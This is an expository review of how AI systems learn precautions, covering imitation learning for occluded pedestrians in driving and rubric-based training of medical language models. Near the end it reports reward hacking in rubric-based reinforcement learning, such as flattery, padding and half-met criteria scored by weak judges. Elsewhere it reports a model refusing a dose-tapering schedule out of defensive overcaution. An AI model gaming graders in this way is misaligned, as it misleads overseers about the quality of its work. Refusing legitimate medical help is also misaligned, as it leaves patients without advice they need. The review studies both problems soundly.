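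Foster and colleagues later proved that the learner's total error need only grow in proportion to the length of the task if training uses a suitable loss, the same network makes every decision, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. That result suits tasks that involve choosing from a list, such as picking the next word in a text. For continuous actions such as steering and braking, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of a simple policy can grow exponentially, even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance. These results describe worst cases, and when Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous, performance did not get worse as the task got longer.

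Simchowitz and colleagues also found that the exponential growth can be avoided if the policy commits to several actions at a time or the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies remedies of both kinds. Varied demonstrations of passing parked vans are hard to get, since a skilled driver probably passes most of them in much the same way.

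### Corrections and takeovers

Ross and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developers train a policy on the expert's demonstrations and then let it drive. The expert gives the right action for each situation the policy got into. The developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. In the racing game, each round added about one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track. In the van example, DAgger could add a scene in which the car is ten metres from the van and still doing 30 mph. The expert would say to brake. Ordinary demonstrations can't include this scene because the expert never gets that close at that speed.

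DAgger's guarantee weakens as the policy's mistakes become harder for an expert to recover from, so it is weakest for the mistakes that anticipatory judgment is meant to prevent. The extra cost is roughly *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Drifting within a lane adds very little, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. But if the policy fails to slow for a van with a child behind it, even an expert may be unable to prevent a collision. In the worst case, *u* is as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than the one for behavioural cloning.

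Letting an unfinished policy drive on real streets is also dangerous, so developers can instead use takeovers, in which a safety driver supervises the policy and takes the controls when something is going wrong. The safety driver's recorded actions become training data. With latent hazards, however, the takeover tends to come late. If the safety driver waits until the child appears, the recording shows an emergency stop, although the useful correction would have been to ease off a few seconds earlier. If nobody steps out, the safety driver may never intervene, so the policy's failure to slow goes uncorrected.

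*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) similarly criticises earlier takeover methods for training only on what happened after the takeover and producing policies with thin safety margins. Its system, TakeVLA, adds language-based training on the moments before the takeover and lets the policy practise in reconstructions of the scene.

A system can also trigger the takeover automatically. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system called SAGE uses a model to predict the next few moments and hands control to an expert when a risk score passes a threshold. The score combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the model's uncertainty, and the threshold is lower in situations the model has been predicting badly. This could produce earlier corrections than a human supervisor would. But the score rises only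 if the model already predicts danger or is uncertain about the scene, and a van on an ordinary street might cause neither.

### Inferring what the expert wants to avoid

Behavioural cloning copies what an expert does without representing the purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. In a well-known version from 2004 by Pieter Abbeel and Ng, the developers list features of the task, such as speed, harsh braking and time spent close to hidden spaces. The computer gives each feature a trial weight and finds the policy that would earn the most reward under those weights. If that policy passes hidden spaces faster than the expert does, the computer increases the penalty for doing so and finds a new policy, repeating the process until the policy and the expert score about the same on every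 feature.

Inferring an expert's goal is appealing because the goal can apply in situations where no one has demonstrated what to do. A policy that only copies drivers passing vans has no example to follow when passing a hedge or a builder's skip. A penalty for passing hidden spaces at speed would cover all three, but only if someone had included hidden spaces in the list of features.

An expert's goals are hard to infer from behaviour because many different goals can explain it. Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with anything the expert does. More realistic goals can also be hard to tell apart. A driver who slows beside a van may want to avoid hitting a child, avoid an opening door or protect the car's paint. These goals would lead to similar speeds beside this van, but different speeds beside a van parked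 behind railings that no child could get through.

A system that sees only a driver's behaviour also can't separate how likely the driver thinks the harm is from how bad the driver thinks it would be. Suppose one driver puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 and the loss at 10,000 units, and another puts them at 1 in 100 and 1,000 units. By the threshold rule described earlier, both should slow whenever the loss from slowing is less than 10 units. Now suppose the loss from slowing is 0.5 units and accident records show that the true chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. A system that had inferred the first driver's figure for the harm would expect slowing to prevent 1 unit of loss and should still slow, while one that had inferred the second driver's would expect it to prevent 0.1 and should not. The two drivers' recordings are identical, so a developer would have to ask them for their estimates.

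Inverse reinforcement learning does not necessarily avoid compounding errors either. The result Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions also applies to any version that learns only from recordings, without trying out its policy.

### Why a precaution is hard to copy

Even in perfect recordings, precautions make up very little of the data. Suppose a policy chooses an action ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If an expert passes 20 vans in that hour and slows for about three seconds at each, the precautions account for 600 of those actions. A policy that ignored every van but otherwise matched the expert would still choose the right action 98.3% of the time. A developer who looked only at the average loss might think the policy was nearly finished.

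Hidden hazards are rarer still. In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that imitation struggles with hidden road users because recordings of real traffic contain few encounters with them. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) describe the same imbalance in *Don't double it*. When developers divide hidden areas into points and train a network to predict which are occupied, empty points vastly outnumber occupied ones. An earlier system compensated by giving each occupied point a weight of 50 in training.

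Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* that a policy can't learn a direct link from a dangerous object to a safe action when the object is out of sight. This seems too strong, because when a van hides a pedestrian, the van is still visible, and a policy could learn to slow down for it. But the argument does explain why the policy depends so heavily on the expert. If nobody in the recordings steps out from behind a van, the expert's change of speed is the only sign that the van matters.

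Like a regression, the policy may then learn to slow for the wrong cue if most of the vans in the recordings are on narrow streets. A policy that slows for narrow streets would have almost the same loss as one that slows for vans, but it would pass a van on a wide road at full speed and slow down on an empty narrow street. More recordings from the same streets wouldn't correct this.

The car's own behaviour can mislead the policy in the same way. In 2019, Pim de Haan and two colleagues gave the example of a camera view that includes the brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off and it never starts to brake. They called this causal confusion. The car's recent speed could have a similar effect beside a van. Once the expert has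 begun to slow, "keep slowing" is an accurate prediction at nearly every moment. It fails only at the start of the slowing, when the driver recognises the van as a precursor cue.

### Pedestrians inserted into real scenes

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026), Luo, Sheng and colleagues addressed the shortage of hidden pedestrians by adding them to traffic scenes. They built three-dimensional computer models of 140 scenes from recordings of real traffic. They then added to each scene a parked vehicle and an adult or child who walked out from behind it. Each scene had a paired control with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

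The expert was a program that slowed the car to 4 metres per second (about 9 mph) before its front reached the parked vehicle, whether or not there was a pedestrian. If one appeared, the program waited half a second to imitate a driver's reaction time, braked, stopped a metre short and moved off once the way was clear. If nobody appeared, it continued at 4 metres per second past the danger point and then sped up.

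Luo and colleagues trained three existing driving models on this program's behaviour. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, which use a language model and camera images to plan the car's path. Both are small by 2026 standards, with language models of two or three billion parameters. The third, LAW, has no language model. The first of five training rounds used 500 new pedestrian scenes, and each later round used 400. After each round, the researchers measured how much warning time the model needed to avoid the pedestrian and generated more scenes of the kinds it still failed. Four-fifths of the training data came from ordinary driving, so that the models would not forget how to do it.

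The main test used 200 pairs of scenes based on 20 locations that the models had not trained on. The pedestrian became visible between 1.1 and 2 seconds before the car would reach the danger point. At set moments along the expert's route, the researchers asked each model for a plan covering the next few seconds and checked whether the car would hit the pedestrian if it followed that plan. The table shows the results before training and after five rounds.

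| Measure | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive | LAW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plans that avoided the pedestrian | 0.261 → 0.579 | 0.390 → 0.765 | 0.967 → 0.791 |
| Plans that slowed before the parked vehicle | 0.100 → 0.575 | 0.297 → 0.631 | 1.000 → 0.872 |
| Pairs in which the pedestrian's appearance clearly shortened the plan | 0.090 → 0.115 | 0.045 → 0.185 | 0.035 → 0.550 |
| Unnecessary braking with no pedestrian | 0.000 → 0.013 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 1.000 → 0.006 |
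| Progress with no pedestrian (expert = 1) | 0.751 → 0.914 | 0.884 → 0.733 | 0.113 → 0.872 |

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive learned to slow early, which accounts for most of their improvement, but they remained weak at braking once the pedestrian appeared. One might expect nearly the opposite, since a visible pedestrian is a much clearer signal than a parked van. The measure may be part of the reason. It compares plans at the first moment when any of three cameras can see the pedestrian, and ReCogDrive, which uses only the front camera, may not have had the pedestrian in view by then. This can't be the whole explanation, because AutoVLA uses all three cameras and did even worse.

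Avoiding the pedestrian is a poor measure by itself. Before training, LAW had the best score of all because it hardly moved. Training lowered its score but made it able to drive.

#### Training without the controls

Luo and colleagues also trained ReCogDrive without the paired controls. The share of plans that avoided the pedestrian rose to 0.944, compared with 0.751 for a version trained with the controls for the same number of steps. But progress in scenes with no pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224, and the plans hardly changed when a pedestrian appeared. Without the controls, every inserted vehicle in the training scenes was followed by a pedestrian, so the model had learned to brake for the vehicle as if a pedestrian would always step out. The model still met the researchers' limit on unnecessary braking, with a rate of 0.050 against a maximum of 0.10.

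The main score partly rewards the same fault. It includes a plan made half a second before the pedestrian becomes visible, when the two scenes in a pair still look identical. A model that planned to continue at 4 metres per second, as the expert does when nobody appears, would be recorded as colliding. These early plans make up nearly a fifth of the total, so a score close to 1 would be suspicious.

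The controls also can't show whether the parked vehicle is what makes a model slow down, because they remove the pedestrian but leave the vehicle in place. Some training scenes had nothing added, and the models' errors on ordinary driving did not rise much, which suggests the models had not begun to slow everywhere. A stricter check would remove the parked vehicle and leave everything else the same.

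#### When the models drive

In the main test the models only made plans, and the expert's route determined what they saw. Luo and colleagues then let each model control a simulated car in 163 of the test pairs. After the five rounds of training, AutoVLA's plans had improved, but it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6% before training. Compounding errors are a likely reason, because the training scenes all followed the expert's route and the model was now following its own.

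Two rounds of DAgger-style training fixed this. The model drove, the expert program supplied the right plan for each situation the model got into, and the researchers retrained the model on those plans. AutoVLA's collision rate fell to 12.3%. ReCogDrive had not had the same setback, but its rate also fell, from 9.8% to 4.9%. Both models also got past the danger point safely far more often. This is strong evidence that expert corrections for the situations a policy gets into are still worth collecting, 16 years after Ross and colleagues proposed the idea.

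The last test used a real van in an empty car park, where the researchers pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. ReCogDrive passed without the safety driver braking in one of five runs before training and in four of five after the five rounds. When the dummy appeared, the trained model was typically travelling at 2.9 metres per second, compared with 4.0 before training. With only five runs each, the difference in safe passes could easily be chance. The version with the extra DAgger training, which had been the best in simulation, passed only two of five runs. Luo and colleagues suggest that its training had improved the first half-second of each plan at the expense of the rest.

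#### What the models learned from

Because the expert was a program, the study shows that AI systems can learn a precaution that somebody has already put into words. "Slow to 4 metres per second before any parked vehicle that blocks the view" is a rule a driving instructor could dictate. The models still had to recognise such vehicles in camera images without guidance from the rule. But they could not learn which vehicles deserve more caution, because the program treated them all alike.

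Luo and colleagues note that human drivers could provide the demonstrations instead. Experienced drivers would presumably slow more for a van outside a school than for one on an industrial estate, and might not be able to say exactly why. If a model trained on their driving made the same distinctions in new places, that would be evidence that it had learned something tacit. The human data would be noisier than the program's, and a model could associate the differences in speed with the wrong features, so the test would need many more kinds of scene.

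### Mapping the hidden risk

Developers can also estimate what might be in the hidden area directly, without demonstrations. The oldest methods assume the worst. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a system that assumes an endlessly long vehicle is about to come out at top speed. This protects against almost anything, but it can make a car drive so cautiously that it gets stuck in dense traffic. It may also be dangerous, because other drivers can't predict what the car will do. When applied to the threshold for a precaution, the worst-case method treats every hidden hazard as certain, however unlikely.

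Wang and colleagues measured how much time this wastes. In a driving simulator, a car approached a crossing where a parked truck hid pedestrians who walked out at random times. Their own controller interferes with the car's speed only when needed to keep the estimated chance of a safe passage above a chosen level, such as 90%. They compared it with a worst-case controller, which brakes whenever it detects any risk, and with TransFuser, a driving policy that other researchers had trained on demonstrations by an expert program. The table gives the share of 50 runs without a collision and the average travel time, for three starting points.

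| Controller | 180 m away at 2 m/s | 120 m away at 6 m/s | 60 m away at 2 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen level of risk | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Worst case | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| TransFuser | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
| Holding a set speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The worst-case controller was hardly any safer than the controller with a chosen level of risk, and it took about twice as long from two of the three starting points. The objection that worst-case planning is too cautious therefore seems right, at least for this crossing. The comparison with imitation is less fair. Wang and colleagues used the published version of TransFuser without training it on this crossing, and they suggest that the unfamiliar scene may explain its collisions. Their own controller had a large advantage because they calculated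 its risk estimates by running the simulator with the same pattern of pedestrians that it then faced. On a real street, those estimates would require measuring how often people step out.

A risk map can cover a whole neighbourhood instead of one crossing. Jia and colleagues divide the road into small squares and give each a risk based on how much hidden traffic is likely to pass through it and whether that traffic could hit the car. A network learns to predict these risks from the road layout and the area the car can see. For each point on the route, the planner adds a penalty equal to the risk times the square of the car's speed. Halving the speed cuts the penalty by three-quarters, so the car slows where the risk is high and keeps going where it is low. In tests on recorded traffic, the method improved the average time to collision by 1.67 times, and the minimum by 0.78 times, compared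 with a leading earlier method.

To get enough examples, Jia and colleagues generated hidden vehicles designed to steer towards conflict with the car. The network therefore learns where a collision could happen, but not how often one would. Its outputs rank places by danger but aren't probabilities, so a developer can't directly compare them with the drawbacks of slowing down. Someone has to choose the weight on the risk penalty, which determines how cautious the car is. The method also places hidden road users only in traffic lanes, so it would need changes before it could handle a child behind a van.

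Unlike copying, a risk map lets an engineer see why the car slowed. If the map shows a high risk beside a speed bump and none beside the van, the mistake is obvious. Risk maps can also use indirect cues. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe systems that treat other drivers as sensors, so that a car braking sharply near a crossing suggests a pedestrian whom the following car can't yet see. The braking driver may only have spotted a parking space, however, so such a cue can raise the estimated risk but can't confirm that a pedestrian is there.

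### Learning from simulated outcomes

The other alternative to copying is reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and training favours those that earn more reward. In a simulator, a car can encounter a child behind a van thousands of times without hurting anyone. The policy doesn't need an expert, and it may learn precautions that no expert has demonstrated.

In practice it may not discover even the obvious one. Hu and colleagues built a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked truck. A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone lost 10 points for a collision and earned 5 for reaching its goal, but it still hit the pedestrian after long training. SAGE, which combines reinforcement learning with expert takeovers, began cautiously and learned to pass the truck safely and more smoothly. The expert in SAGE was a policy trained on human driving and human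 corrections, so this comes closer than Luo and colleagues' study to passing on human judgment. But Hu and colleagues describe no matching runs without the pedestrian, so we can't tell whether SAGE learned to anticipate this hazard or to be cautious near trucks in general.

Hu and colleagues also compared SAGE with a method that only imitates takeovers, using a small robot vehicle that had to get past obstacles indoors. The imitation method succeeded in 70 of 80 runs and SAGE in all 80. In one task, the expert usually stopped when an obstacle crossed the vehicle's path, and a policy that only copied the expert would have done the same. SAGE eventually found a way around behind the obstacle. This shows that learning from outcomes can improve on an expert's response, but it doesn't show the same for anticipation, because the obstacles were not hidden pedestrians.

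How cautious such a policy becomes depends on the reward and on how often the hazard appears in the simulator. Suppose the policy loses 10 points for a collision and 0.1 for slowing for a van, and slowing always prevents the collision. Slowing then increases the expected reward if a child steps out at more than 1 van in 100. Like a human learner, a policy trained in a simulator with a child behind every third van would learn to slow for every van. At a more realistic rate of 1 in 1,000, it would learn to drive past without slowing, because that would maximize its expected reward.

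The developers could correct this by penalizing collisions far more heavily, but if children stepped out only as often as they do in reality, the policy would need a great many runs to encounter enough of them to learn from. They could instead have children step out more often in training and adjust the reward for the difference. Either way, they need to know how often children step out on real streets and how much delay is worth accepting to avoid hitting one. An expert's demonstrations contain only a combined answer to these two questions, and it may be wrong.

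## Training AI systems on expert critiques and written criteria

Experts can often recognise poor judgment that they couldn't have described in advance. A physician listing everything a good answer about back pain should contain would probably forget something, as the surgeons did when they taught, but might notice immediately that a particular answer lacked a crucial warning. Critiques use this ability. They can also cover mistakes that the expert would never make and so could never demonstrate.

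Suppose someone tells a language model that their lower back has hurt since they moved some furniture, and asks for stretches. The model describes three suitable stretches and adds, correctly, that most back pain clears up within weeks. In rare cases, though, a slipped disc presses on the nerves at the base of the spine, and without prompt surgery the person may permanently lose control of their bladder. Early signs include numbness around the groin and trouble urinating. The person has mentioned neither, so the hazard is latent. The model has left out the precaution, a single sentence telling them to go to hospital immediately if either sign appears.

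### Four ways to give the feedback

#### Rankings

The physician compares answer A, which lacks the warning, with answer B, which includes it, and chooses B. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an expert prefers one answer:

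*P*(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If the reward model starts by giving A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives a 27% probability of choosing B. The physician chose B, so training raises B's score and lowers A's. If the scores reach 1 for A and 2 for B, the probability is 73%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

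A ranking is quick to give but doesn't include the reason. B might have won because it was longer or friendlier. The scores also reflect how consistently experts prefer an answer, not how much the difference matters. If two out of three physicians prefer the answer with the warning, the fitted gap in scores is ln 2, or about 0.7. If nine out of ten prefer a friendlier opening, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the model would get about three times as much reward for friendliness as for a warning that could prevent a disability. If both answers lack the warning, ranking them can't reveal the omission.

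Who does the ranking also matters. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. All three agreed on 55% of the pairs, which means any two agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians agreed only 60% to 64% of the time with the ordinary users who had originally ranked the answers.

#### Written corrections

The physician could instead add the missing sentence to answer A and explain why it is needed. This identifies the fault exactly and, like the paired interviews described earlier, may record some of the physician's reasoning. But the correction doesn't show how widely it applies, so a model could learn to add the sentence to every answer about backs, or only to answers about moving furniture.

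The simplest way to use corrected answers is to fine-tune a model to reproduce them, but Lyu and colleagues found that this generalised badly. They had GPT-5.1 write three improved answers to each of 3,000 medical questions, using a model's draft, a clinician's ideal answer and the criteria for a good answer. They then trained a small model on all 9,000 improved answers. The small model's score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 new questions showed no lasting improvement.

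#### Criteria used as a reward

The physician could also write a list of criteria, often called a rubric, for answers to this question. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each one. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe, criterion *j* has a weight *wⱼ*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

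*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*.

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose the warning is essential, suitable stretches are important, reassurance is optional, and the mistake to avoid is recommending bed rest. The original answer meets every criterion except the warning, so it scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, and would score 1 if the warning were added.

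During training, the model writes several answers to each question (16 in this study), and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If none of the 16 includes the warning, they all lose the same number of points and the criterion has no effect, so the model has to produce the warning occasionally before the criterion can reinforce it. The physician also has to remember to include the warning in the list of criteria, or the original answer earns a perfect 1.9/1.9.

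#### Principles of professional conduct

Finally, the physician could write a general principle, such as "consider what could go badly wrong for this person, and tell them what to watch for". A judge can use it to rank answers, or a model can use it to criticise and revise its own. It applies to back pain, headaches and medicines, including questions nobody has thought of yet. But it doesn't include the fact that numbness around the groin is an emergency. Both the model and the judge must have learned that already. Otherwise, the judge may accept a vague suggestion to see a doctor if the pain gets worse.

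### What physicians' criteria have achieved

The best-known collection of medical criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). Criteria can carry positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, so an answer can gain points for useful content and lose them for harmful content.

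OpenAI designed HealthBench as a test, but other researchers soon used its criteria for training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 others.

| What the model was trained on | Score on new questions |
|---|---:|
| Experts' answers, to copy | 20.4% |
| A single rating from an AI judge | 23.9% |
| A single rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
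| Criteria an AI wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria an AI wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Models trained on physicians' criteria scored 14 points higher than models trained to copy experts' answers. Some of that advantage comes from the test, which uses similar criteria to score answers. Criteria written by an AI that could see a reference answer worked about as well as the physicians', which suggests that experts don't have to write every criterion themselves, as long as the process draws on their knowledge somewhere.

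Lyu and colleagues compared several of these kinds of feedback more directly. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria for each of the 7,034 questions after seeing which answer most of the physicians preferred. Physicians then edited the drafts to produce a second set. The researchers also worked with physicians to condense the edited criteria into 119 principles, which GPT-5.1 used to generate a third set. The table shows how a small model scored after training on each set. HealthBench Hard contains the 1,000 hardest questions, and the last column comes from a separate test.

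| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 from physicians' rankings | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Generated from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Generated from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement on the hard questions came from the drafts, before physicians edited them. The edits added four points to the overall score but lowered the safety score by almost as much. Physicians spent 632 hours on the project, or about five minutes per question, split between at least two of them. In that time they could correct a list, but they probably couldn't think of everything that could go wrong for the patient.

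The principles did as well as the physicians' edits and take much less effort to apply to new questions. However, GPT-5.1 chose which principles to apply partly by how urgent it judged each question to be. One principle for possible emergencies is to specify when and where to seek care, which the back pain answer needed to do. GPT-5.1 might not have chosen that principle if it had classed the question as routine. Choosing the right principles can therefore depend on recognising that a seemingly routine question could involve an emergency, which is the judgment the training is meant to teach.

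*ConRub-Med* (2026) achieved better results by training a model of similar size on criteria that combine the output of several AI models. This raised the model's score on HealthBench Hard by 32.7 points to 39.0. Two experts both rated 99.3% of a sample of these criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% for criteria from a single AI model. However, a list of relevant criteria can still omit the most important one.

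A model trained on written criteria might also outperform the experts who wrote them. On HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench from April 2026, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This fits the idea that people can recognise a better answer than they would write. But physicians writing to a colleague tend to be brief, and a scoring system that gives points for each item included favours long answers.

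A comparison based on physicians' ratings supports the same conclusion. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model answers for OpenAI, which turned their comments into criteria. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing those from GPT-5.5 Instant with those from older models and other physicians. The new model was less likely than either to miss a red flag or fail to refer someone for care. OpenAI attributes the improvement to both the physicians' work and general advances in its models, so we can't tell how much came from the critiques.

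### A target above the minimum

Anthropic has applied the fourth kind of feedback to conduct in general. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from them. Claude is meant to consider what an exemplary professional would do in its position, which is a much higher standard than avoiding fault. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to use their experience rather than follow rigid checklists. It keeps strict rules for cases where mistakes would be so severe that predictability matters more than judgment, such as requests for help with biological weapons.

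One of their examples is close to the back pain case. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug in a program probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. Similarly, someone who asks for stretches wants a healthy back and would want to know about a danger they hadn't asked about.

Askell and colleagues also argue that narrow rules can teach the wrong lesson. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics came up, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. This would resemble defensive medicine. The constitution treats excessive caution as a real downside, so a model that added ten warnings to every answer would not meet its standard either.

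Anthropic applies the constitution through more familiar kinds of feedback, using it to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). The early evidence is encouraging. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers split the document into 205 rules and found that newer models, trained on the constitution, were much less likely to break them than older ones. But newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways, and counting broken rules measures only whether a model meets a minimum standard, which is lower than the one the constitution sets.

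A more basic limit is that a model learns what an exemplary professional does largely from what people have written. Some of the cues that the neonatal nurses used to spot infections were not in any textbook. A model told to act like an excellent nurse could be more attentive and still miss them. Principles can make a model use more of what it has learned, but somebody still has to supply the knowledge that experts haven't written down.

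### Critics may not notice what is missing

A missing warning is harder for a critic to notice than a wrong statement, because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. If critics mostly penalise wrong statements, a model can improve its score by saying less.

Omissions appear to be the main danger in medical answers from AI systems. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on real requests for advice that general doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

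*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found that the way critics score an answer can hide its omissions. The study gave 60 medical scenarios to six AI models, most of them leading models in early 2026. One AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, also checked whether the answer included each of six to eight critical actions that a physician had listed in advance. Using this list, Claude found at least one harmful omission in 551 of the 767 answers that both judges scored, and Gemini had given 477 of those 551 a zero.

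Two physicians who scored 100 answers by Gemini's method agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the scoring instructions rather than a weak judge. Under those instructions, a refusal could score no higher than 1 if it referred the person to help they could use. The instructions are probably only part of the explanation, because Claude gave higher scores than Gemini even when both used the same ones. That difference averaged 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 points between the two methods. Physicians also checked only seven of the answers scored by the stricter method, so some of the omissions it found may not have been harmful.

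Not all of these omissions were failures to anticipate. In one scenario, a patient was about to run out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly and asked how to reduce the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five attempts, but gave one in all five when the question seemed to come from a psychiatrist, so it evidently had the information. Gringras compares the refusals to defensive medicine and suggests that training may penalise harmful statements much more heavily than harmful omissions.

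#### Asking what is missing

Critics can get round this problem by deciding what an answer needs before they read one. Wu and colleagues did this for 100 cases. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, with three ratings per action. An AI system that failed to recommend an important action automatically lost marks, even if a reader would have missed the omission. For the back pain question, a physician could first write down the two or three worst things that might be wrong with the person, then check whether the answer allows for each.

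A critic can also look for gaps after reading an answer. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt instructing an AI reviewer to find even the smallest omission that could do a patient very slight harm. A reviewer with those instructions will find something wrong with almost any answer. It would be better to ask the reviewer what could plausibly happen to the patient in the next week that the answer doesn't prepare them for, and how likely and how serious it is. Developers could then apply the threshold rule for precautions.

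When Wu and colleagues prompted AI systems to give complete recommendations, general models improved, but specialised clinical search tools, which had started with the lowest error rates, got worse. People also don't always act on an AI's good suggestions. In a randomised study with 101 physicians, AI assistance improved their plans, but they often left out valuable recommendations the AI had made.

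### Criteria may turn judgment back into a checklist

When a physician writes the criterion "warns about numbness around the groin", a judgment becomes a checklist item. A model trained on many such items might learn a long list of warnings and still miss a danger that isn't on it, which is the same problem that minimum standards have.

Unlike a nurse with a checklist, a model in training doesn't see the criteria when it answers. It has only the patient's question and is scored afterwards. The criteria also differ from question to question, so to score well on new ones, the model has to learn what an expert would look for in each case. This is much closer to judgment than following a list is.

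Some of the evidence supports this reply. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model with one fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, and it did worse than models trained on criteria specific to each question. Lyu and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on more questions worked better than repeating fewer questions, as one would expect if the model were learning something general. The model in ConRub-Med also gained 17 points on a multiple-choice science test, where it could not have earned marks by meeting medical criteria.

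Models learn to meet the easy criteria first. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model to follow complicated instructions, using criteria written by experts. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. Anticipatory judgment is mostly a matter of content, so a model's average score could rise considerably without any improvement in that judgment. Developers should therefore report scores on criteria about latent hazards separately.

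It also helps to write each criterion in terms of its purpose. "Tells the person which changes would make this an emergency" is harder to satisfy with a memorised sentence than "mentions numbness", and it applies to a headache as well as a sore back. But such a criterion is harder to judge, and a judge that makes more mistakes is easier to exploit.

### Models may learn to please the grader

Any reward only approximates what the expert wanted, and training reinforces whatever increases it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "rubric exploitation" for answers that score well on the criteria while violating their intent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the ways models do this.

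In the most informative study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the criteria. They trained a small model on medical questions with one AI judge, and checked the model's answers with three stronger judges not used in training. At intervals, they identified the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for and measured the share of that credit that all three stronger judges rejected.

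With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65%. A typical mistake was to give full credit for half of a requirement. In the back pain case, an answer might mention numbness but not say to go to hospital. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score partway through training and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the better judge kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge their rewards, so some of their gains may not have been real.

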